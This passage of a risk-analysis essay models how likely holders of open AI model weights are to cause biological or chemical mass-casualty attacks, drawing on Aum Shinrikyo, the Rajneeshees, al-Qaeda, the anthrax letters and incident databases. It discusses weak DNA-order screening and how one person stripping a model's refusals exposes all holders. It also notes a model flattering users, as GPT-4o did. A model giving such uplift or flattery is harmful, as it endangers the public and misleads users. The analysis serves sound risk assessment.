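Sotos's remark is false when P is the same for everyone but unknown. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that P is one in 100,000 for all 10,000 entities, and a 99 per cent chance that it is zero. The average is still one in ten million, but the chance of surviving 700 years is 99 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in his calculation. He based the remark on the positive exponent in his survival formula, (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of entities and y the number of years. But when that exponent is greater than 1, the chance of survival falls more and more slowly as P rises, so uncertainty about a shared P makes survival more likely than the average P alone would suggest.

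Both kinds of variation are probably present among the holders of a model. A few holders are much more dangerous than the rest, but this has little effect on the probability once Λ includes them. Our uncertainty about whether any holder could cause a catastrophe changes it a great deal.

### Attacks that inspire other attacks

One attack can also make another more likely. Researchers model this with a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, which is also used to predict earthquake aftershocks. The simplest version in *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) has a constant background rate of attacks and two parameters that set how much and for how long each attack raises the rate above it. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) distinguishes "immigrant" attacks, which come from the background rate, from their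 descendants, which earlier attacks trigger.

Let n be the average number of further attacks that each attack directly inspires. One background attack then leads to n attacks, which lead to n² more, and so on. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to a very different problem, gives the sum of this series as n/(1 − n). After adding the original attack, a background count of Λ produces this many attacks in total:

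Expected attacks = Λ/(1 − n)

If each attack directly inspires an average of n = 0.5 further attacks, imitation doubles the total. If n is 0.9, the total is ten times what it would be without imitation. If n is 1 or more, the calculated total grows without limit, although in reality potential attackers would run out or governments would respond.

Imitation doesn't affect the chance of a first attack, since there is nothing to imitate yet. If the background rate is 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one attack in the first year is 9.5 per cent, whether n is 0 or 0.9.

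Using past attacks to estimate the rate can therefore mislead. Suppose recorded attacks average one a year but come in short clusters of ten, with a new cluster starting once a decade on average, so most years have no attacks. An analyst who treats the attacks as independent will estimate a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack next year, but the true figure is about 9.5 per cent. The table gives the corrected chance for several values of n, assuming that each cluster ends in the year it starts.

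| Further attacks each attack inspires (n) | Average size of a cluster | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5% |

It is hard to know which row applies. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) describes a study that divided violence in Iraq between 2003 and 2007 into background events and events triggered by earlier violence. Organised insurgents carried out much of that violence, and a planned campaign produces clusters even if nobody is copying a stranger. The terrorism review notes that the parameters vary between regions and may change over time. A value of n from one conflict is therefore a poor guide to how holders of an AI model would react to a stranger's attack.

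Amodei suggests that mass murderers follow something like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, although no new technology explains the change. If he is right, biological attacks may be rare partly because no famous attack has made them attractive to imitators. A first success with an open model could then increase p for all the other holders, who would still have their copies. It would also alarm governments, whose new defences might make a second attack harder.

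### Organised groups

Members of a terrorist group don't decide separately whether to attack. If fifty of them download a model, their copies may represent a single decision, and the effective number of holders is smaller than fifty. But the group can do things that none of its members could do alone.

Suppose a thousand people each have a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a year. If they act independently, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is 9.5 per cent. Now suppose they belong to twenty groups of fifty, each of which makes one decision. If each group is as likely to attack as one person was, the chance of at least one attack falls to 0.2 per cent. If pooling skills makes each group 200 times as likely to attack, the chance rises to 33 per cent. Organising people into groups raises the expected number of attacks when a group's chance of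 attacking, divided by its number of members, is higher than the chance each person had alone.

Pooling can easily have an effect that large when a task requires several uncommon skills. If a task requires four unrelated skills, each of which one person in ten has, then one person in 10,000 has all four. A group of fifty has a 98 per cent chance of having all four among its members. The group is thousands of times more likely than an individual to have the necessary skills, although it also has to keep fifty people committed and quiet.

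A model that supplied three of the four skills would raise a lone person's chance of having all four from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The group's chance would rise only from 98 to more than 99 per cent. Such a model would therefore help individuals most, and there are many more individuals than groups. Some attackers would still have an advantage in materials, money and secrecy.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the kind of attacker they have in mind before they test a model. His five levels of organisational capacity are individuals or clusters of up to four people, informal groups, groups with specialised roles, organisations with a central command, and institutions with a hundred or more members. The levels draw partly on an earlier analysis of 254 terrorist cases from 1970 to 2007. Larger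 organisations can divide work, recover from failures and retain knowledge when members leave. Zhang also cites research that links both size and connectedness to lethality.

He also lists technical skill, prior knowledge, infrastructure, money and available time, and warns against judging an attacker by only one attribute. A small extremist cell could have little money but considerable expertise and patience. The safety policies of twelve developers define these attributes loosely. Some describe an attacker's education or budget, while others mention only "terrorists" or no specific attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions. Without such descriptions, it is unclear whether an estimate of p applies to a person or an organisation, or what N should count.

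The choice of N can matter more than the exact value of p. If each of Sotos's 180,000 scientific authors had a one-in-a-million annual chance of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. If an attack instead required a billion dollars to hire scientists and buy equipment, only the 2,755 people and families wealthy enough to pay for it would count, and the median would be 251 years. A requirement for money or organisation could therefore greatly reduce the effective N.

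### What makes up the apocalyptic residual

People who have never met can still have related motives, because they share an ideology or have lived through the same events. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that discussions of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual pay little attention to who belongs to it. He argues that its membership isn't fixed, and that a useful study would examine which experiences and characteristics lead someone to join.

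Ćirković himself proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of these people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and after years of mistreatment she invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth. Ćirković thinks totalitarian rule can lead some people to embrace its contempt for ordinary values and others to despise humanity altogether.

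This mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how common it is. Ćirković cites scholars who have described the morbid side of totalitarian ideologies, but he doesn't estimate the fraction. He also acknowledges a counterexample in the novel, where Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised through deep ecology. Totalitarianism may therefore be one of several sources of apocalyptic motives.

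A shared source of radicalisation can make p vary from year to year. Suppose the expected number of attacks is 0.01 in each of nine years of a decade and 0.91 in the tenth, when an extremist movement is at its height. The chance of at least one attack is 1 per cent in an ordinary year and 60 per cent in the tenth. Over the decade it is 63 per cent, the same as if the expected number had been 0.1 every year. Temporary surges in motive therefore make short-term forecasts unreliable, but they do not necessarily reduce the long-run risk as permanent uncertainty about p does.

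Ćirković also worries that defences could enlarge the residual, because more surveillance and policing might stop some attackers but radicalise others. If surveillance stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people making them, the number of successful attempts would not change. If it increased the number of people by only a fifth, successful attempts would still fall by 40 per cent. He favours resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising people where possible. He also expects that even a very dangerous technology would require some minimum number of people working together.

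### Intent and ability

The preceding examples treat ability as unrelated to the wish to kill. Amodei thinks the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today is probably disciplined and highly educated, perhaps with a doctorate in molecular biology, and has a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner who does want to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline to release a plague.

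He accepts some exceptions, including the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had members with scientific training. But he thinks the pattern has protected us, and that a sufficiently capable model would end this protection by giving the loner the skills of a trained virologist.

Suppose a model has ten million holders and one in a million is a misuser, someone who will attempt mass murder with its help. How many of these ten misusers can carry out the attack depends on how common the ability is among misusers, which may differ from how common it is among all holders.

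| Ability among misusers | Expected capable misusers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000, the same as among all holders | 0.01 | 1% |
| One in 10,000, because motive and ability are negatively correlated | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One in 10, because the model supplies most of the ability | 1 | 63% |

If motive and ability are negatively correlated, as in the second row, treating them as unrelated overstates the initial risk tenfold. It also understates the model's effect, giving a hundredfold increase in capable misusers when the actual increase is a thousandfold. The number of holders and the number of misusers are the same in all three rows.

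Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is an objection to Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. He replies that people who succeed at a difficult attack must have had the ability, even if most people with the motive don't. This selection effect is real, but it explains only the education of those who carried out difficult attacks. If people who commit simple attacks are also unusually well educated, the negative correlation becomes doubtful. Education is also an imperfect measure of the relevant ability, since a degree in engineering or law doesn't teach people to handle pathogens.

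The third row also assumes that the model can supply whatever the misuser lacks, including the patience for months of careful work. If only one in a hundred misusers with enough technical help had that patience, the expected number of capable misusers would fall from 1 to 0.01, the same as in the first row and ten times the number in the second.

The effect will probably also be gradual. In January 2026 Amodei thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to take someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. The link between motive and ability would then weaken first for people who already had some technical training. Amodei adds that experts who do have the motive could use a model to cause more destruction, which would increase the deaths per attack even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

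### Barriers that all holders face

Some obstacles affect every attacker at once. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Good screening lowers the chance of success for every holder of every model, including those who have removed its safeguards, but if screening fails, it may fail for all of them.

Suppose that an average of ten attacks a year would succeed without a barrier, and that the barrier stops nine in ten. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, one attack a year gets through on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Now suppose that the barrier has a 90 per cent chance of stopping everyone and a 10 per cent chance of stopping nobody. The average is still one attack a year, but the chance of at least one is only 10 per cent. If the barrier fails, about ten attacks succeed.

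Adding barriers also helps less when they can fail for the same reason. Two barriers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would both fail only 1 per cent of the time if the failures were independent. If both relied on the same faulty list of dangerous sequences, they could fail together almost 10 per cent of the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly points out that multiplying the chances of avoiding each of several catastrophic outcomes doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding them all, because the outcomes can overlap or share causes.

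DNA screening appears to have been a weak barrier. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026, he reported that the United States had no federal requirement for providers to screen orders. Causing a pandemic takes much more than getting an order fulfilled, so the result measures a gap in one barrier, not the probability of an attack. Amodei supports mandatory screening as a complement to safeguards on AI systems, since neither is sufficient alone.

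The argument from large numbers applies to suppliers too. If each of 38 suppliers had an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous order, the chance that all of them would refuse would be less than 2 per cent. Dependence between suppliers could help the defenders, because a common standard could raise every supplier's chance of refusing and shared warnings could ensure that one refusal alerted the others.

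A model's built-in refusals are also a barrier that all holders share, because they download the same file. If one skilled person removes the refusals and publishes the altered model, people without that skill can use it too. The chance that refusals hinder a given misuser therefore depends largely on whether anyone, including a well-meaning researcher, has published a version without them.

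## Groups and individuals who tried to cause mass casualties

The calculations so far have used invented rates, because very few people have tried to kill on a large scale with biological or chemical weapons. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, scientists and years to work. Its sarin killed about 20 people, but its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a bibliography of writing on this kind of terrorism, notes that both those who discount the threat and those who take it seriously cite Aum as evidence.

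### What Aum wanted and what it had

Aum began in the mid-1980s as the yoga studio of Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1985 Asahara was predicting an apocalypse, and at first he said that his followers would help to avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it by attacking people. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation triggered the final change in his teaching.

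By then the cult had killed people. A follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, and Asahara ordered members to burn the body in secret. The following year they murdered the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, his wife and their one-year-old son. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle personally committed the cult's crimes. Each crime made the next one easier and gave them another reason to stay.

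*Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) puts the cult's worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and cites one leader's estimate that the cult was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. The money came from donations, expensive courses, computer shops, restaurants, extortion and illegal drugs. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing the facilities' purpose. Despite its size, Aum therefore counts as roughly one potential attacker when calculating the probability that at least one holder misuses open model weights.

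The cult was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, though most were young and inexperienced. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

### The biological programme

Most of what outsiders know about this programme comes from a 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. A second edition of the report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), added more analysis. Before the study, Bleek writes, nobody seems to have questioned these people in detail about the biological work. The Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons,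 which had killed people.

In 1990 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill. The cult had tested the liquid on mice, which showed no ill effects, and one member had fallen into a tank of it and nearly drowned but was not poisoned.

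That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. It resumed work in 1992, concentrating on anthrax. In 1993 it released material from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters and from a truck. Several members breathed some in and reported no illness. Bleek considers the most plausible explanation for both failures to be that Aum never had a harmful strain of either bacterium.

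*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) cites a count of ten failed attempts by Aum to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. These attempts were not independent. If the cult never had a harmful strain, all ten were bound to fail, and they provide hardly more evidence than a single failure would about the chances of a group that did have one. Olson raises the possibility that some releases caused casualties that doctors missed or attributed to other causes, but Bleek's later evidence from cult members makes this less likely.

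### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme was more successful. The cult built a plant disguised as a shrine and openly bought first-rate equipment for it. Olson describes the design as crude by industrial standards but intended to produce thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. Bleek reports that Aum also tried to assassinate individuals with several other chemical agents and consistently failed.

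On 27 June 1994, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, a city of 300,000 people northwest of Tokyo. They were targeting three judges who seemed likely to rule against the cult in a property dispute. Seven people died, and an eighth victim died in 2008. Another 500 people went to hospital, where about 200 stayed for at least a night.

On 20 March 1995, members of Asahara's cult released sarin on five trains converging on central Tokyo, and the attack affected 15 stations. Asahara knew the police were about to raid the cult, and Olson says the aim that day was to kill as many police officers as possible. The cult wanted to bring on the end of the world, but it used its only effective weapon of mass murder to influence a lawsuit and to delay a police operation. Its leaders also expected to survive the apocalypse, so they fit only loosely into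 Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members would act even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Sources disagree about the casualties in Tokyo. Olson gives 12 deaths and just under 3,800 injuries, with nearly 1,000 people needing hospital care. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. A newspaper column quoted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) gives 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries, while CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention. The death toll has risen to 14 in recent counts because some victims died long afterwards. The injury figures vary more because they may count people who were injured, saw a doctor or needed a hospital bed, and many people went to hospital because they feared they had breathed the gas.

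The death toll is a poor measure of what Aum could have done. Its plant was out of use at the time of the Tokyo attack because of an accident the previous summer, and the cult had failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart it. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation argues in *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011) that only luck and the cult's strange internal dynamics prevented something much worse. This is plausible for sarin, which Aum could make, but much less plausible for the biological programme, which had no working weapon.

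### Why the biological programme failed

The scientists lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task, often beside someone experienced, and cannot fully write down. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo had studied viruses and was not well versed in producing dangerous bacteria. Living organisms are sensitive to handling, and a beginner may not know which of many possible mistakes has spoiled a culture.

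The cult's leadership also hindered its weapons work. Asahara could order and pay for a weapons programme without asking anyone, but the people he put in charge were not always good judges of the work, and they exaggerated their progress to please him. Projects changed with his enthusiasms, and at various times the cult pursued the Ebola virus, uranium mining in Australia and a supposed earthquake machine. Many members were short of food and sleep and regularly took LSD. Asahara explained the repeated failures by claiming that the United States had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

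Secrecy also hindered the leaders. They did most of the important work themselves, which kept it quiet but cut them off from people with the skills they needed. They did not order bacteria from legitimate collections because they feared that someone could trace the purchase. Danzig's team, in the observations that Wittes reprints, expects other groups to face the same trade-off between secrecy and finding competent help.

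The police barely investigated Aum, but their few interventions did a lot of damage to its weapons programme. Arrests in 1990 led the cult to abandon its facilities, which the officers did not know existed. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in programmes like this.

The cult also had trouble spreading the material. One member recalled that a pump for the anthrax "spouted like a whale", and the leaders misjudged the wind. Bleek thinks any one of several problems would have been enough to make the cult fail. If it had obtained a harmful strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded in growing it, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and even then its equipment was so poor that few other people, if any, would have become ill.

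### The Rajneeshees

A different cult carried out the largest biological attack in American history with far fewer resources. The followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh moved from India to a ranch in Oregon in 1981 and built a town there, which soon led to bitter disputes with their neighbours. In 1984 they wanted to win control of the county government but were heavily outnumbered, so Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, proposed making local voters too ill to go to the polls.

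Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the community's medical company, produced salmonella bacteria in a converted shed. The company had bought its supplies legally, and only a few people knew about the plan. Turner and colleagues report that other members attributed Puja's position to her loyalty to Sheela rather than to her ability. That September, teams of followers contaminated food in ten restaurants in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500 people, and 751 people got food poisoning. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, 45 of them needed hospital treatment, but nobody died.

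The death toll was low because of the cult's purpose as well as its means. The Rajneeshees chose an illness from which healthy adults usually recover, although a newborn baby and its mother barely survived. They regarded the poisoning as a test before election day, and Sheela said she was disappointed that more people had not fallen ill. Their later attempts to contaminate the town's water supply failed and probably could not have worked. They also lost the election, and closer scrutiny by health officials would have made it hard to repeat the restaurant attack.

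Health investigators concluded in November 1984 that the restaurants had handled food improperly. A congressman, James Weaver, accused the cult in a speech the following February, and critics called him paranoid. The attack was confirmed only when the community collapsed and members confessed. A small group without exceptional talent can therefore carry out a biological attack and nearly escape detection, if it only wants to make people ill. This does not show that amateurs could cause thousands of deaths, which would require a different organism and a way to spread it widely.

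### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to kill large numbers of Americans, and they looked into biological and chemical weapons before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's second-in-command, wrote in a 1999 memo that they had become aware of such weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer in Kabul. The warnings encouraged Zawahiri, whereas Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, had decided that American warnings were a trick.

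Al-Qaeda had money, safe territory in Afghanistan and many willing recruits, but few scientists. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the group had to look for someone to take over its biological programme and found Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied in the United States. He spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. Al-Qaeda lost its safe territory in the American invasion that autumn, and the Malaysian authorities arrested Sufaat when he returned home in December. Videotapes that CNN obtained in 2002 showed dogs dying in what appeared to be al-Qaeda's tests of a poisonous gas. None of this work is known to have led to an attack abroad.

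It's hard to say what Sufaat would have achieved with another five years. He had less time than Aum's scientists, who failed, so his lack of results proves little. Al-Qaeda already had a plan that relied on hijackers, pilot training and aeroplanes, and it killed almost 3,000 people without a biological weapon. Lone attackers often choose non-biological methods too. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto but used a bomb and guns. Bleek notes that no evidence had emerged that he obtained anthrax or the means to produce it. An easily available alternative can thus keep someone intent on mass murder from ever attempting a biological attack.

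### The anthrax letters

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died, and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory for many years. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the mailing as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period, and says the researcher stole the material from his own laboratory.

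Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. An expert panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. *Infectious Disease Threats in the Twenty-First Century* calls the motive unknown, though investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for his vaccine work. Some of the letters advised the recipient to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. Sending the anthrax by mail also limited the number of victims.

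If the FBI was right, one insider succeeded where a wealthy cult with its own laboratories had failed. He already had the skill and access to a dangerous strain, and he needed no accomplices who might talk. Turner and colleagues mention other insiders, including a laboratory worker who deliberately infected coworkers in 1996. They also cite an American commission that was more worried about biologists becoming terrorists than about existing terrorists acquiring the skills.

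Such people are rare, however. In a discussion of nuclear facilities, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2014 Bulletin* (2014) says that an insider who volunteers makes an attack easier, but that this presumably happens too seldom for terrorists to rely on. The anthrax letters are an exception to Amodei's claim that ability and murderous intent seldom go together, but one exception among many thousands of qualified scientists doesn't refute it.

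### How incompetent are terrorists?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the success or failure of a biological weapons programme depends largely on how the work is organised and managed, and on the social environment in which scientists share knowledge. She does not consider obtaining materials the main obstacle. She finds the same constraints in Aum and South Africa's relatively small programme as in larger ones. Secret programmes suffer most, because people who hide their work from each other learn less from each other. This lack of shared learning explains Aum's difficulties better than a shortage of money or qualifications does.

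Other researchers have found that many terrorists are careless even with ordinary weapons. *How Smart are Islamic Terrorists?* (Schneier, 2009) cites a report by the political scientist Michael Kenney, who describes the attackers he studied as determined, somewhat adaptable and "surprisingly careless". Even the 11 September attacks involved basic errors. Kenney distinguishes the technical knowledge in a manual from the practical judgement people gain through experience, and he thinks militants are particularly short of practical judgement.

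Daniel Byman and Christine Fair argue that most terrorists are incompetent in an article that appeared in The Atlantic as "The Case for Calling Them Nitwits". About half of the Taliban's suicide bombers in Afghanistan killed only themselves, and they had not improved in five years (Byman 2010, *Most Terrorists Lack Training, Expertise*). Educated attackers have failed too. The two men who attacked Glasgow Airport in 2007, a doctor and a doctoral student, destroyed only their own car. Byman and Fair contrast them with Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers after months of training in Afghanistan with help from al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They conclude that denying terrorists places to train keeps most of them inept.

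These arguments are good evidence that a person with murderous intent usually has little chance of success, but weaker evidence about the most capable people, who matter most when a single success could be catastrophic. The Week's *The comfort of incompetent terrorists* quotes a column by Sadanand Dhume, who warns that for every bungler like Faisal Shahzad, whose car bomb in Times Square failed in 2010, there is a Mohamed Atta. People like Atta are surely rarer than that, but the estimate of how many people a group might kill depends heavily on how rare they are.

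Aum is the best evidence that terrorists can be competent enough to make such weapons. Despite bizarre beliefs, accidents and years of failure, it made a nerve agent and twice used it to kill people. Danzig's team warns that failed attempts may be a sign of eventual success rather than a source of comfort. But persistence helps only if someone works out what went wrong. Aum learned enough from failure to turn from biology, where it was weak, to chemistry, where it was stronger. It learned little about biology, though, and in 1993 it was again producing large quantities of material without evidence that it had a harmful strain.

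Aum also went unstopped for longer than it should have. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, neighbours made 118 complaints in one day about the smell from its Tokyo headquarters during the anthrax release. Officials had asked to inspect the building the day before, and the cult had refused. It was already suspected of abductions, but the authorities lacked strong evidence of a crime. Bleek adds that officials took samples and did not test them until after the subway attack. Even if police had discovered chemical weapons, they could not have prosecuted the cult for making poison gas, because no Japanese law specifically prohibited it. A group that behaved as conspicuously today would probably be stopped sooner.

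Competent plotters may also be missing from the record. Saideman wonders in *Maybe Some Dumb Ones Are Left* (2010) whether governments have killed or arrested the least able terrorists and left the cleverer ones. The failure of the Taliban's bombers to improve counts against this, though bombers who die in their first attack can't learn from it. A biological attack can also pass for an accident, as the Rajneeshees' did, and Turner and colleagues doubt anyone would have discovered it without the later investigation. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to overlook, even if nobody identified the attacker. Hidden cases could therefore make terrorists look less competent than they are, but few of those cases are likely to be catastrophes.

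According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, but no attack on the predicted scale occurred in that time. The forecasters probably gave too much weight to terrorists' intent and money and too little to the practical difficulties.

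### Which obstacles could a model remove?

A model's effect depends on how many of these difficulties it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has to overcome five obstacles and has a 20 per cent chance with each. Its chance of overcoming all five is about 0.03 per cent. A model that removed one obstacle would multiply that chance by five, but only to 0.16 per cent. A model that removed three would raise it to 4 per cent. The remaining obstacles can therefore keep the risk low even when a model's uplift, the increase it causes in a person's chance of success, is proportionally large.

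Missing knowledge is the easiest obstacle for a model to remove. Endo had trained in the wrong specialism, and a capable model could have answered questions outside his field and suggested why a culture had failed. Such help would be most useful where a trained person needs only written instructions. Turner and colleagues report that the weapons manuals circulating among extremists are often amateurish and wrong, so even a model with no secret information could help by correcting their mistakes.

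Practical skill is harder to supply. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. This argument is strong for laboratory machines that only a specialist can operate, but less convincing for a model that can explain its own advice and respond to a user's description of what happened. The user still has to notice the right details and do the work by hand, and a beginner who can't tell a good culture from a contaminated one may give the model a misleading description.

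An open model could make the greatest difference by helping attackers keep their plans secret. Aum had to choose between keeping its circle small and recruiting people with expertise. A model on a private computer offers some of that expertise without a new recruit who might go to the police or a company that might notice the questions. A model with its refusals removed could also spare a lone attacker the need for accomplices, who sometimes refuse to go through with an attack. Shortly before the subway attack, Aum tried to spray botulinum toxin in a Tokyo station, but a member decided not to load the devices with it.

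A model would help much less with bad leadership, because leaders can ignore the information it gives them. Aum Shinrikyo's tests on mice showed that its toxin didn't work, but its members sprayed it from trucks anyway. A model might have been more candid than subordinates who feared the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, but a model that flatters its users, as GPT-4o did in 2025, could have encouraged the same self-deception.

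A model also can't provide a dangerous strain, a laboratory or favorable weather. It might suggest how to acquire or improvise some of what is missing, but suppliers can still refuse to sell and equipment costs money. These obstacles mattered less to the Rajneeshees, who wanted only a common bacterium, and hardly at all to the insider whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Someone in his position would gain little basic knowledge from a model, although it might help him with tasks outside his field.

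The police can still intervene when an attacker buys supplies, has an accident or draws complaints from neighbours. A model might advise people on how to attract less attention, and a smaller group would leave fewer traces anyway. Still, Aum abandoned its first programme because of an arrest for land fraud, and even a group with excellent technical advice could abandon its own for the same reason.

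## How often such attempts occur and how often they succeed

Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees are famous partly because their attacks were unusual, so they reveal little about how often people attempt chemical or biological attacks. Estimating that requires a count of every attempt, including obscure failures. Researchers have compiled several such counts from news reports, court records and other public sources. In all of them, terrorists seldom use chemical weapons and use biological weapons even less often. However, the share of cases that got as far as an attack is four times higher in one count than in another, mostly because the compilers included different kinds of cases.

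### Three counts

The most detailed count covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced this count, the *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database*, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The database includes attacks, plots and "proto-plots" by perpetrators with an ideological motive.

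*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the enlarged successor, which runs to 2024 and has 593 events, 284 of them attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the 284 involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used a toxin such as ricin, which cannot spread from person to person. At least 546 people died from the effects of the agents, nearly all from chemical ones. Biological agents killed only about 20 people between 1990 and 2020.

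START also maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which covers terrorist attacks with any weapon since 1970 but leaves out plots that never led to an attempt. Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment, has published an analysis of 49 years of attacks that appears to use this database. Explosives account for nearly half of the attacks and biological weapons for about one in 5,600.

For the third count, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, later extended to the end of 2000), Carus investigated 269 alleged cases involving biological agents since 1900. He included ordinary criminals because he had found so few terrorists, as well as people who only threatened to use an agent. He could confirm 180 of the cases, excluding covert operations by states.

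| Count | Period | What qualifies | Cases | Attacks or attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 1990–2024 | Ideological plots and attacks with CBRN weapons | 593 | 284 (48%), of which 28 biological |
| Ouvry | 49 years | Terrorist attacks with any weapon | 201,183 | 344 chemical, 36 biological |
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Terrorism, crime, threats and hoaxes with biological agents | 180 confirmed | 21 (12%) |

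The difference between 12 and 48 per cent is mostly due to threats and hoaxes, which make up 137 of Carus's 180 cases. Without them, 21 of 43 cases reached use, or 49 per cent, almost the same as Binder's figure.

Attackers who manage to use an agent often fail to kill anyone with it. One of the five terrorist groups in Carus's 21 cases, Dark Harvest, dumped anthrax-contaminated soil outside a British research establishment to make a political point, but anthrax in that form was very unlikely to hurt anyone. Of the five, only the Rajneeshees demonstrably harmed people, and none of their victims died. In Binder's data, 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23 per cent, are known to have killed somebody with the agent.

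The two modern counts also give similar worldwide rates. Binder counted 28 biological attacks and attempts in 35 years, or 0.8 a year, and Ouvry counted 36 in 49 years, or 0.7 a year. None caused deaths on a catastrophic scale.

### Missing plots and surplus hoaxes

All three counts rely on public sources, so they miss plots that the police kept secret or that nobody discovered. They probably miss an even larger share of abandoned plots. Binder knows of 32 abandoned CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. He suggests that other bombers and gunmen may have first considered a chemical or biological attack without leaving any trace.

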